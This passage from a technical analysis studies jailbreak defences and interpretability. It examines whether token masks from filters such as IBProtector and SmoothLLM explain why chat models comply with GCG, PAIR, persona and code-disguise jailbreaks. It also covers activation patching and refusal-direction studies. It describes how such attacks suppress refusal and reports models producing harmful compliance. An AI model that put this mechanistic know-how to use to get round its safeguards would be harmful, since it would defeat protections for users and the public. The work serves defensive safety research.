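Liu and colleagues also replaced the small language model inside the extractor. With four different extractors protecting Llama-2, PAIR succeeded 15.0, 16.7, 22.5 and 24.2 per cent of the time. The highest and lowest rates differ by 11 prompts out of 120, or about 1.8 standard errors, so chance could explain much of the difference. They concluded that a small extractor is good enough, which is reasonable for a filter.

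Whether the masks explain compliance depends largely on whether the four extractors suppressed the same tokens. Liu and colleagues don't report how much the masks overlapped or compare extractors trained with different random seeds. Similar success rates don't show that the masks overlapped, since a mask that blanks the odd tokens could succeed as often as one that blanks the even tokens.

### Tests for a code in the mask

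The table shows how four tests might turn out for two masks of the invented prompt. One suppresses only the story and the opening instruction, and the other blanks every second token.

| Test | Story and instruction suppressed | Every second token blanked |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from the gaps alone whether the prompt is a jailbreak | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Look for a harmful request in the kept tokens, as EVAL-X would | Finds it | Probably finds it |
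| Train again with another seed | Similar gaps | Perhaps the opposite gaps |
| Swap the kept and suppressed tokens | Model stops refusing | Model still refuses |

Guessing from the gaps is easy, but a high score is hard to interpret because a good filter also leaves most of its gaps in jailbreak prompts. The tester should at least match the prompts for length, since a classifier could otherwise learn that jailbreak prompts are longer than trivia questions. A score near chance would be more informative, because it would suggest that the gaps don't encode the answer in a simple way.

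Comparing extractors trained with different seeds requires a correction for chance agreement. Two masks that each suppress a random fifth of the tokens will agree on 68 per cent of positions on average, so two extractors that agreed on 84 per cent would be only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Keep-probabilities are better to compare than sampled masks, which differ from run to run even with a single extractor. High agreement wouldn't establish faithfulness, because every extractor might learn the same shortcut, such as blanking short words like "a" and "or".

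Swapping is the most direct of the four tests and needs no retraining. It has to measure refusal, because both halves of the invented prompt lead to almost no harmful compliance. The model refuses the request when it appears alone, while the story and the instruction without the request contain nothing to refuse. A judge would have to separate real refusals from confused replies, especially when the swapped prompt is mostly gibberish. The test is also less useful for persuasive prompts that spread the request through the whole text, since a model might refuse either half even if the mask was good.

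## Comparing a mask with random and rival masks

A mask that suppresses half of a jailbreak prompt might stop the attack even if the tokens were chosen at random. A low attack success rate or a high comprehensiveness score therefore means little until the tester knows how well random masks perform. Results from two 2023 filters that rely on random edits give a rough idea of that performance.

### How much random edits achieve

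*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested its voting filter against GCG's optimised strings by making two copies of each prompt and editing a tenth of the characters in each. The attack succeeded only if both copies led to a harmful reply.

| Edit | Vicuna: attacks that succeeded | Llama-2: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 52.0% |
| Characters inserted at scattered positions | 19.1% | 2.8% |
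| Characters replaced at scattered positions | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Characters replaced in one unbroken stretch | 39.8% | 11.0% |

The last two rows involve the same number of characters, yet attacks on Vicuna succeeded almost three times as often when the edits formed a single stretch. One reason is that a single stretch can miss the attack string entirely. The Llama-2 prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the string. A randomly placed stretch of 16 characters would miss the string 38 per cent of the time, while at least one of 16 scattered edits would almost always fall inside it. A random baseline therefore has to match a mask's spacing as well as its size.

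*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao et al., 2023) proposes RA-LLM, a filter that deletes tokens instead. By default it makes 20 copies of a prompt, deletes a random 30 per cent of the tokens from each, and checks whether the model's replies open with a refusal. If more than a fifth do, it rejects the prompt. Otherwise it returns the model's reply to the original prompt. On Vicuna-7B, RA-LLM lowered the success rate of GCG from 98.7 to 10.7 per cent, and that of popular hand-written jailbreaks from 98.7 to 12.0 per cent.

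The second result suggests that fluent jailbreaks are fragile too, but the voting rule makes them look more fragile than they are. The filter rejects a prompt if the model refuses at least 5 of 20 copies with random deletions. If each copy had a 40 per cent chance of being refused, the filter would reject about 95 per cent of such prompts, even though the model would not refuse most of the copies.

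### The 2024 comparison on Vicuna

Liu and colleagues compared IBProtector with both random filters. They apparently used a single copy of each prompt, which removes the advantage of voting. The table shows their results for Vicuna-13B.

| Filter | GCG attacks that succeeded | PAIR attacks that succeeded | Ordinary questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| SmoothLLM (random character edits) | 24.2% | 68.3% | 90.9% |
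| RA-LLM (random token deletions) | 8.3% | 34.2% | 95.2% |
| IBProtector (learned mask) | 1.7% | 19.2% | 96.5% |

Random deletion achieved 92 per cent of IBProtector's reduction on GCG's optimised strings and 78 per cent of its reduction on PAIR's persuasive prompts. If the comparison were fair, the learned choice of tokens would account for only the remaining 8 and 22 per cent.

However, the comparison did not match the filters on how much of each prompt they changed. IBProtector's masking rate varies from prompt to prompt, while RA-LLM deletes a fixed share. SmoothLLM edits characters, and changing a tenth of them at random would alter about a third of all four-character tokens. The filters also differ in what they leave in place of the original text. In tests by Liu and colleagues, changing only IBProtector's filler shifted PAIR's success rate on Vicuna by up to 17 percentage points, more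 than the 15-point gap between RA-LLM and IBProtector.

RA-LLM's design may also put it at a disadvantage. If a damaged prompt leads to a confused reply that contains no refusal, IBProtector would give the user that harmless reply. RA-LLM, as Cao and colleagues describe it, would instead return the model's harmful reply to the original prompt.

The list of refusal phrases could similarly make SmoothLLM look less effective than it is. Robey and colleagues found that models often responded to heavily edited prompts by complaining of "a series of unrelated words and symbols". That complaint contains none of the listed phrases, so it might be scored as a successful attack. But the three filters rank in the same order on GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, so scoring errors probably don't explain the whole gap.

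Harder tests provide the best evidence that the learned choice matters. When PAIR could keep revising its prompts against the filter, it succeeded on Vicuna 96 per cent of the time against SmoothLLM, 90 per cent against RA-LLM and 52 per cent against IBProtector, compared with 92 per cent against no filter. On prompts from three attack programs that IBProtector had not trained on, the success rates on Vicuna were 81.1, 54.1 and 18.9 per cent, in the same order. But on Llama-2, random deletion did almost as well as IBProtector on those prompts: 3 of 138 attacks succeeded against random deletion and 1 against IBProtector.

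### What a matched test would need

A tester could build random masks from each learned mask by sliding its whole pattern of gaps along the prompt by a random distance, wrapping round at the end. This preserves the number of gaps and nearly all of their spacing. The filler, the number of copies and the judge would stay the same. If *b* out of *K* random masks lower harmful compliance at least as much as the learned one, the probability of ranking that high by luck is

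(*b* + 1) / (*K* + 1).

A learned mask that beats all of 99 random masks gets 0.01.

For jailbreaks this isn't enough, because random masks also damage the request. Suppose the invented prompt has 100 tokens: 20 in the request (R), 40 in the story (F), 10 in the opening instruction (O) and 30 that don't matter. A mask that suppresses exactly F and O lowers harmful compliance to 0.02. A random mask of the same size would suppress about half of R, and if that made the request unreadable, harmful compliance would be 0, so the correct mask would score worse than the random one. The tester therefore needs a second set of random masks that leave R alone, and should run both kinds on a matching harmless prompt to check for confusion.

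Masks made by simple rules are also useful rivals. GCG's string comes after the request, so a rule that suppressed the second half of every prompt would beat most random masks on GCG without using any information about the target model. Applying one prompt's learned mask to another prompt of the same length would show how much of the mask's success comes from position alone.

Hu and colleagues came closer to a matched test with Token Highlighter, since their control shrank randomly chosen tokens in the same way. Liu and colleagues report no such control for IBProtector. Adding one would require more replies from the target model but no further training.

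### When random search beats established methods

Beating an established attribution method may be easier than it sounds. Hase and colleagues compared several methods on text classifiers, typically allowing each one 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Their random search uses the passes to score random masks and keeps the best one, while LIME uses them to fit its surrogate formula.

The comparison covered five datasets, each with ordinary classifiers and with classifiers also trained on masked inputs. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of the 10 cases. The largest gap was 21.5 points on SNLI, where LIME scored 20.00 and random search −1.54 with ordinary classifiers (lower is better). The smallest of the nine gaps was 0.07 points, well within the margin of error. LIME beat random search on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 10 cases.

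Only parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random masks, repeatedly tries a similar mask in place of each one, and keeps the new mask if the score improves. On BoolQ, with ordinary classifiers, its comprehensiveness was 72.8 points, compared with 55.8 for random search and 16.8 for integrated gradients. A mask that beats only integrated gradients may therefore still be poor.

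The comparison favours random search, which chooses a mask using the same score that the researchers then report. LIME is instead designed to estimate the influence of every token. The result shows that LIME is bad at finding masks with good sufficiency scores, which isn't quite the same as being unfaithful.

A mask optimised for a score isn't faithful just because it scores well. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 masks on a jailbreak prompt with 100 replies each, and every mask has the same true effect, leaving harmful compliance at 50 per cent. The standard error of each measured rate is 5 percentage points, so the best mask will seem about 16 points better than average by luck. Sampling fresh replies would reveal that error, but it wouldn't reveal that a mask scores well only because the model reacts oddly to the particular wording of the altered prompt, since the model would probably react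 the same way again.

### Raising the score on purpose

Hsia and colleagues showed how poorly a score can measure what it is supposed to by wrapping a detector around a film-review classifier. When the detector recognises a masked review, the wrapper sets the classifier's confidence to 1 or 0, whichever improves the score. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention weights from 0.18 to 0.89. Random highlights scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it.

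The paper's title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being good when people target it. One reply is that nobody would build a real chatbot this way, and that comparing against a random baseline reveals most of the inflation. Subtracting the score for random highlights leaves attention with 0.24, not far from its 0.17 without the wrapper.

However, the subtraction doesn't restore the ranking. Without the wrapper, LIME scores 0.37 above random highlights, integrated gradients 0.25 and attention 0.17. With the wrapper, attention ranks first and LIME last. Hsia and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each method, so these scores don't all come from the same wrapped model. A random baseline corrects for a model's odd behaviour only if the model reacts the same way to random masks as to the mask being tested. A chatbot that refuses any prompt full of stray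 full stops would probably react the same way to both.

### Tests that rank methods differently

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about which mask is better, and other tests disagree with both. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, make small edits to a text, such as replacing words with synonyms, until a classifier changes its answer. They then compare the explanations before and after. If *τ* is the rank correlation between the two sets of token scores, from −1 to 1, the adversarial sensitivity is

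1 − (*τ* + 1) / 2.

They argue that a model must have had different reasons for its two answers, so a faithful explanation should differ between them. The table shows their results for a BERT classifier on short film reviews.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sensitivity to synonym edits |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
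| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.53 |

The plain gradient does better than the gradient multiplied by the input on comprehensiveness, but far worse on sensitivity. This matters for Token Highlighter, which uses the length of the plain gradient.

The edited texts are complete sentences, so the test avoids much of the damage that deletion causes. But it needs its own baseline, because a method that produced new random scores each time would have an average *τ* of 0 and a sensitivity of 0.5, nearly as high as that of integrated gradients. Methods with signed scores may also have an advantage when there are only two labels. A word that counts towards one label counts against the other, so their rankings would reverse whenever the answer changed. Manna and Sett describe the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It may not even be necessary,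 since one word could change a model's answer while most of its reasons stayed the same.

Some disagreement comes from comparing masks that keep different amounts of text. In Zhao and Aletras's soft sufficiency test, a method that scores every token 0.8 preserves far more of the prompt than one that scores most tokens 0.2. It may therefore seem more sufficient even if it ranks the tokens no better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount. Even then, some methods found compact evidence that was enough for the answer, some found broad evidence whose removal changed the answer, and others spread their scores over nearly everything. A comparison of prompt filters would need the same correction.

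The score for random choices can vary widely between tasks. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports a recovery score, where higher is better, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random tokens scored 22.78 on factual questions, 52.39 on questions about a passage and 85.93 on film reviews. A score of 80 would therefore be well above the random score on factual questions but below it on film reviews.

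Rezaee and colleagues measure how much of an answer survives with only the selected sentences, minus how much survives without them. Random selections scored below zero, as expected if they contained less than half of the text, because the remainder would then usually preserve more of the answer. Zero is therefore not the right reference point for this measure either. Methods that matched words between the prompt and the answer did better on one version of the test because of the shared wording. A similar bias could affect jailbreak masks, since a harmful answer often repeats words from the request.

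*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) found that integrated gradients and attention-based methods often had low or even negative soft sufficiency scores (higher is better) on Qwen2.5-3B and other language models. The paper's own method came first on every combination of model and task. Given what Hase and colleagues found, it would be useful to test random search on the same models with the same budget.

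### Explanations of scrambled models

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of baseline in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed its explanations. Some methods still highlighted similar outlines, which must have reflected the edges in the picture more than anything the classifier had learned. Plain gradients passed this check, although they came last in Manna and Sett's comparison. Passing is weak evidence of faithfulness, because random scores would change too.

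Scrambling Vicuna's weights would be an unfair test of IBProtector's masks. Once trained, the extractor takes only the prompt as input, so its masks would stay the same even though it was trained using the original Vicuna. Training a new extractor on the scrambled model would be fairer, but a scrambled model produces gibberish and can neither refuse nor comply. A copy of the model from before its safety training might work better. If an extractor trained on that copy produced the same masks, it would be hard to argue that they showed why the safeguards had failed.

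### Limits that no better score can remove

Some methods have a limit that doesn't depend on the choice of test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves such a limit for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the inputs don't interact, each one gets the score it would get on its own.

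Suppose two models each have a single input, whose real value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. As the input increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while the second's climbs from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Past that point, the first output keeps rising and the second keeps falling. Completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both models, so a user who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output.

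The theorem generalises this by showing that no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to distinguish two such behaviours better than guessing would. The proof assumes that the input can vary continuously around its real value, that the baseline extends outside that range, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to include functions with suitable bends, as families of neural networks normally are.

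The methods also failed on average in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments on eight standard datasets. These experiments address the objection that the theorem describes a worst case and that trained models may be better behaved than the ones in the proof. However, the theorem doesn't cover most prompt masks. Token Highlighter's and IBProtector's scores aren't complete, and a part of a prompt is either present or absent. The researchers expect their proof to extend to inputs with discrete values, but only if there are more than a few such values.

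Still, the Shapley values for the invented prompt have the same weakness. They are about 0.50 for the request, 0.21 for the story and 0.19 for the opening instruction. A second model in which each part independently added those amounts would have the same Shapley values, but deleting the story would lower harmful compliance by 0.21 in that model and by 0.35 in the first. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model many times. Here, an auditor would delete the story, keep the request and count the harmful replies.

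*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit. When inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (in a different sense of "complete"). Suppose one model relies more on the first of two such inputs, and an equally accurate model relies more on the second. A faithful ranking orders the inputs differently for the two models, a stable ranking orders them the same way, and a complete ranking doesn't allow ties.

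An auditor who studies a single model can give up stability across models. IBProtector's extractor needs that stability when it protects several chatbots, because it gives them all the same masks. The other option is to allow ties, for instance by reporting that the story and the opening instruction are interchangeable.

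## Checking a mask against the model's internal states

The tests so far edit the prompt and record the reply. Researchers who have a model's weights can also leave the text alone and change the model's internal states as it processes the prompt. This avoids fillers and broken sentences, and it can show whether the tokens in a mask influenced the model's compliance. It can also reveal causes that no mask over the user's words could mark.

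### Activation patching and sparse features

A token's state at a given layer is its embedding after the model's updates up to that point. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of a state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes.

The direction of copying determines what the test shows, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers a jailbreak version of it. Copying states from the refused run into the jailbreak run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the refusal. Copying states from the jailbreak run into the refused run tests whether the states they replace are necessary to maintain the refusal.

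Each state mixes many kinds of information, so copying a whole state doesn't show which kind mattered. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each state from a few features in a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible states, and people label it by looking at the texts where it is most active, such as requests for computer code. The labels are guesses, and some features fit no clear pattern.

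### How LOCA works

LOCA, a method by Kumar and Ahuja, uses patching and sparse features to look for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse one jailbreak prompt. It requires a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version of it that succeeds.

The two prompts usually differ in length, so LOCA repeats or skips the request's states to match the number in the jailbreak. If the request has 20 tokens and the jailbreak has 100, each state from the request is paired with five positions in the jailbreak. Both prompts use the same chat template, a set of fixed markers that software adds around the user's text, so LOCA pairs the markers after the user's text one to one. It ignores the states before the user's text because they are identical in both runs.

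LOCA then estimates the effect of every possible change at a chosen layer. Let *D* be the KL divergence between the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the plain request and to the jailbreak. Let *h*ᵢ be the jailbreak run's state at position *i*, *g*ᵢ the paired state from the refused run, and *v* the direction of a feature, with length 1. Moving that feature to its value in the refused run should change *D* by about

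(∇ᵢ*D* · *v*) × ((*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) · *v*).

The estimate is how fast the divergence changes along the feature, multiplied by how far the feature has to move. If the divergence falls by 2 per unit and the feature has to move 1.5 units, the estimate is −3.

LOCA makes the change with the most negative estimate, replacing *h*ᵢ with

*h*ᵢ + ((*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) · *v*) *v*,

which leaves the rest of the state alone. It then runs the model again, recalculates every estimate and picks the next change. The recalculation matters because one change can make another unnecessary.

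Like Token Highlighter, LOCA uses gradients, but its estimates have a sign and account for the size of the change. It also makes each change and measures the actual effect. Across 28,000 changes on Llama, the estimated and actual effects had a correlation of 0.81, and the errors were largest at the earliest layer tested.

### About six changes on Llama

Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on four chat models, allowing up to 20 changes per prompt. The paper is inconsistent about the number of prompts. The caption to the main results gives 50 jailbreak requests, but the text gives 225 eligible prompts for Llama and 140 tested prompts for Gemma-3.

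| Model | Average changes before refusal | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 to 8 | Early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | From layer 36 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 10 | Layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | Layer 10 |

Two earlier methods, which Kumar and Ahuja adapted for the comparison, usually failed to restore refusal even after 20 changes. Both average their gradients over all the tokens and rank the possible changes only once. To see whether this explained why they did worse than LOCA, Kumar and Ahuja tested two weakened versions of LOCA on Gemma-2. One averaged the gradients and ranked once, and the other used a separate gradient for each token but still ranked once. The full method did better than both versions.

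This comparison favors LOCA, because LOCA picks changes that reduce a divergence the paper also reports as a measure of success. In a more independent check, a judge model assessed complete replies to 50 of the Llama prompts, and LOCA again prevented more harmful answers than the earlier methods did.

However, the judge read only replies produced after all 20 changes, so it didn't test whether six are enough. The counts in the table use only the first token. A prompt counts as refused once the model's most likely first token matches that of its original refusal.

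This measure fails when the refusal and the harmful reply begin the same way, as they did for 10.0 per cent of eligible pairs on Llama and 5.5 per cent on Gemma-2. In one of the paper's examples, the harmful reply opens with "I cannot", then switches persona and answers. LOCA then has almost no divergence to reduce, yet the prompt already counts as refused.

### One prompt at two layers

Kumar and Ahuja examine one explanation for a prompt that gives Llama a persona with special privileges and asks about acquiring firearms illegally. Two changes at layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests, at the word "assistant" in the template just before the reply. The other weakened a feature associated with requests for code, at a punctuation mark in the user's text. They conclude that the persona suppressed the model's response to harm and made the request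 resemble a harmless coding task.

At layer 3, the same prompt needed five changes: two in the template, two at punctuation marks and one in a word about making things up. The final change strengthened a feature labelled as associated with harmless questions. If that label was right, the change should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted the feature.

Across the two layers, only one of the seven changes was at an ordinary word the user had typed. Turning these results into a mask would give a single punctuation mark from layer 11 and three tokens from layer 3.

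### User text, punctuation and the template

The wider results on Llama follow a similar pattern. LOCA mostly selected positions in the user's text at layer 3, had no strong tendency towards either the text or the template at layer 7, and selected template positions more often at layer 15. The user's text here is the whole jailbreak prompt, so the layer 3 result doesn't show whether the harmful request or its wrapping mattered more.

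These preferences are also hard to interpret without comparing them with chance. The firearms prompt had more than 600 tokens, followed by about five template tokens, so a random choice would land on the template less than 1 per cent of the time. On a prompt like that, an even split between user text and template at layer 7 would be a strong concentration on the template, whereas choosing mostly user text at layer 3 might be no better than random.

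LOCA also shifted towards punctuation in the middle layers. Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation, so this is partly the same result, although some of the punctuation it chose was in the user's text.

Despite these results, the user's words may still be the right tokens to mask. Each state can draw on all the text before it, so by the middle layers the state at a full stop or a template token may hold a summary of the whole prompt. Patching that state changes what the model has gathered from the user's words. Deleting the full stop might have no effect, because the model could gather the same information at another token. A patch in a middle layer therefore shows where the information is, but not which words it came from.

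It is better to compare patches with a mask in early layers, where the states have had less chance to mix. The results on punctuation also suggest that IBProtector's full stops may be less neutral as fillers than they look, since models may use punctuation to collect information.

### Causes outside the user's words

The template can affect whether a model refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the user's text were missing. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples in which a safety-trained reasoning model refused harmful prompts with the usual formatting and complied without it. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, report that many models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template for safety decisions.

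A mask can't mark any of this, because the template isn't part of the text it covers. That doesn't matter when comparing the plain request with the jailbreak, because the template is the same for both, so its presence can't explain why the model refused one and answered the other. It does matter to a developer who releases a model's weights, since anyone running the model can change the template. Similarly, a stricter system prompt might have prevented the harmful answer, but neither LOCA nor a mask would show that.

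The template can also carry the influence of the user's words to the reply. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied prompts containing GCG's optimised strings on Gemma-2-2B. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it updates a later one. Almost all the successful attacks failed when the researchers stopped the template tokens after the user's text from attending to the string, but attacks failed only occasionally when they stopped the reply's opening words from attending to it.

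In a second experiment, copying attention outputs at the template from successful attacks into failed ones, using 300 pairs with the same request, made most of the failed attacks succeed. The two experiments support the idea that the string affects the reply through the model's internal states at the template.

This is the clearest case in which internal evidence agrees with a mask. Token Highlighter's marks on its GCG example all fell inside the string, where the causal path begins. But Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked the whole string at once, so they didn't test whether the tokens Token Highlighter chose mattered more than the rest of the string.

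### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model can internally represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal states at the last token of the user's text and the last token of the template. At the end of the user's text, the states for harmful requests that the model had answered resembled those for harmful requests it had refused. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests it had answered. On Llama-2, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a similarity of only about 0.1 to the direction separating refusal from compliance, where 1 would mean the same direction.

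To test whether the directions play different roles, the researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction to the models' states changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous because the refusal direction might make negative words such as "No" more likely. In a discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that it may trigger the wording of a refusal more than a decision to refuse.

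Different jailbreaks seem to affect these signals differently. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both at the end of successful jailbreak prompts on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Kind of jailbreak | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Active | Suppressed |
| Persuasive rewording (PAIR) | Suppressed | Active |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

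The harmfulness signal returned while the model was writing its answer, after it had begun to comply. The signal returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and more weakly for the code attack.

The result for PAIR is puzzling because the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. It also conflicts with the claim in the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress refusal while the model reads the prompt. A single direction may be too crude a measure of refusal. These measurements are also correlations. Chua and colleagues then trained the model to activate both signals together, which cut the average attack success rate to less than a quarter of the original. However, the training also included explicit refusals of harmful requests, so the improvement can't all be credited to linking the signals.

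If the table is right, a mask is more likely to explain why a persona prompt works than why a persuasive rewording does. With a persona prompt, the model still represents the request as harmful but something else prevents the refusal, so there may be words outside the request for the mask to mark. When PAIR rewords a request, the new wording itself may make the request seem harmless.

Experiments on attention heads provide more direct evidence about the wrapping. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* identified a group of heads that respond to harmful requests but are suppressed in successful jailbreaks. The researchers weakened these heads on plain requests that Llama-3-8B normally refused. Weakening eight of them raised harmful compliance from about 0 to 95.0 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for 21 random heads. On Llama-2-7B, the figures were 81.6 per cent for eight of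 the identified heads and 10.2 per cent for 20 random ones.

In real jailbreaks on these models, the suppression came mostly from the wrapping, as it did on Llama-3-70B. This supports masks that mark the wrapping as the cause of compliance, but it doesn't show which words of the wrapping matter, because the researchers added up the contributions of all its tokens. They also weakened the heads by a chosen amount instead of copying values from a jailbreak run. They present this weakening as enough to cause compliance, but don't claim that every attack works this way.

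Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that different attacks work in different ways. They built the collection that Kumar and Ahuja later used, of 10,800 prompts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict whether an attack would succeed from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On attack methods included in the training data, the probes were at least 70 per cent accurate on all five models and more than 80 per cent on three. On methods left out of training, average accuracy was usually below 70 per cent and often worse than guessing, except on a Mistral model with little safety training.

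That is weaker evidence for different mechanisms than it seems. Success rates varied between attack methods, with a median of 26 per cent and a best of more than 90 per cent on the Mistral model. A probe could therefore predict success by recognising the attack method, and it would then fail on unfamiliar methods even if all the methods worked in the same way. Kirch and colleagues partly answer this objection. They used the probes to alter the models' internal states, and harmful compliance became more or less common as intended. The probes therefore detect something that affects compliance, but different attacks could still share it.

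### Where attention goes

Attention-based accounts seem well suited to checking masks because they assign a number to every token. In *Attention Slipping*, Hu, Chen and Ho (2025) measured the attention a harmful request receives as a share of what it receives without any wrapping. As GCG optimised its string against Gemma-2-9B, the median share fell from about 0.8 to 0.3. The string was always 60 tokens long, so the fall wasn't due to the prompt getting longer.

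The same researchers tested whether Token Highlighter, a filter they had developed, reverses this loss of attention. On four models, stronger filter settings raised attention to the request and lowered the attack success rate. This is the closest published test of a mask-based filter against a model's internal states.

However, it doesn't show that the choice of tokens was right, because SmoothLLM's random edits also restored some attention. Weakening or breaking up the wrapping may let the model attend more to the request no matter which words a filter selects.

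The results also don't establish that lost attention causes compliance. Hu and colleagues designed a defence that concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and it blocked attacks about as well as Token Highlighter. They suggest that the model might focus on the harmful request and refuse it, or focus on the wrapping and lose track of the request. The attack would fail in both cases, but only the first would support their account.

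### What a restored refusal proves

Changing a model's internal states can restore a refusal without reversing whatever made the model comply. Similarly, pressing the brake can stop a car with a stuck accelerator, but that doesn't show that the brake had failed.

LOCA partly guards against this by using values from the same model's refusal of the same request, so it only changes features that differed between the two runs. But suppose a model refuses if either of two signals is strong, and a jailbreak weakens both. Restoring one signal would bring back the refusal, so LOCA could stop there. Weakening only that signal in the plain request would not have made the model comply, because the other signal would still have triggered a refusal.

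Copying states in the opposite direction, from a jailbreak run into a refused one, would expose the problem. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) does this with individual attention heads. LOCA's explanations would be more convincing if its changes also passed such a test.

Another reason for caution is that LOCA worked about as well when Kumar and Ahuja paired the jailbreak's tokens with randomly chosen tokens from the plain request. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety information. If so, the changes may work by adding a general signal of harm, without necessarily restoring what the jailbreak removed at a particular word. They compared how well the pairings worked, but not whether LOCA chose the same positions each time.

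LOCA also has so many possible changes to choose from that it might find a few that alter the first token for reasons unrelated to how the jailbreak worked. The firearms prompt had more than 600 positions, and the feature numbers in that example run past 125,000, which gives at least 75 million possible changes at each step.

Patching can also create states that no real prompt would produce. *reward-lens* (2026) notes that this is especially likely when researchers replace a component with zeros. LOCA copies values that occurred naturally in one run, but combining them with the rest of another run may still produce such a state.

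Steering, which adds a direction to a model's states instead of copying values from another run, can restore refusal but also make the model refuse harmless prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), adding a harmfulness direction to the states of a small Qwen model under attack restored refusal for 71 to 83 per cent of harmful prompts, but the model also refused 40 to 50 per cent of harmless ones.

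Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, tested several steering methods on harmless prompts that shared the wording or structure of harmful ones, and found a similar problem. In the worst case, one method raised Gemma-3-4B's refusals of harmful prompts from 18.2 to 87.1 per cent, but the share of similar harmless prompts that the model didn't refuse fell from 98.8 to 28.4 per cent. Other methods did much less damage, so the problem isn't inevitable. Kumar and Ahuja report no such test for LOCA. One could make the same changes when the model is given a harmless prompt with the same persona, and check whether it still answers.

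### Measuring agreement with a mask

To compare a mask with patching results, a tester should use the same model and pair of prompts for both. They could copy the early-layer state at each position in the user's text from the refused run into the jailbreak run, then measure how much harmful compliance falls. Judging complete replies would avoid the first-token problem. The agreement score would be the share of the total effect that comes from tokens the mask marks as causing compliance. For IBProtector, those are the suppressed tokens.

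Suppose patching gives these results for the 100-token version of the invented prompt:

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share of the patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Framing story (F) | 40 | 60% |
| Opening instruction (O) | 10 | 25% |
| Harmful request (R) | 20 | 5% |
| Everything else | 30 | 10% |

A mask that suppresses F and O would account for 85 per cent of the effect. Random masks of the same size would average 50 per cent. If the effect was spread evenly within each part, a mask that suppressed every second token would also account for 50 per cent. The tester should also patch whole sentences at once, in case some tokens are redundant.

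To trace effects in the template back to the user's text, the tester could block attention from each sentence of that text to the template, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with the optimised strings, and see which block brings back the refusal. The tester should separately report any effect that doesn't trace back to the user's words, since no mask could account for it.

Internal signals could also help show whether a model refuses a masked prompt because it recognises the request or because the prompt is damaged. Recognition is more likely if the harmfulness signal is as strong as it is for the plain request, while damage is the better explanation if the signal is weak. The tester would also need to run masked harmless prompts, in case the full stops alone raise the signal.

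Nobody appears to have published either comparison for a prompt filter. Starting with Token Highlighter would take fairly little work, because Hu and colleagues have already run it on Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Kumar and Ahuja used. LOCA takes about seven seconds to choose 20 changes. But both methods use gradients and focus on how the reply begins, so they could agree because they make the same errors. Patching each sentence directly and judging the full replies would take longer but provide a more independent check.
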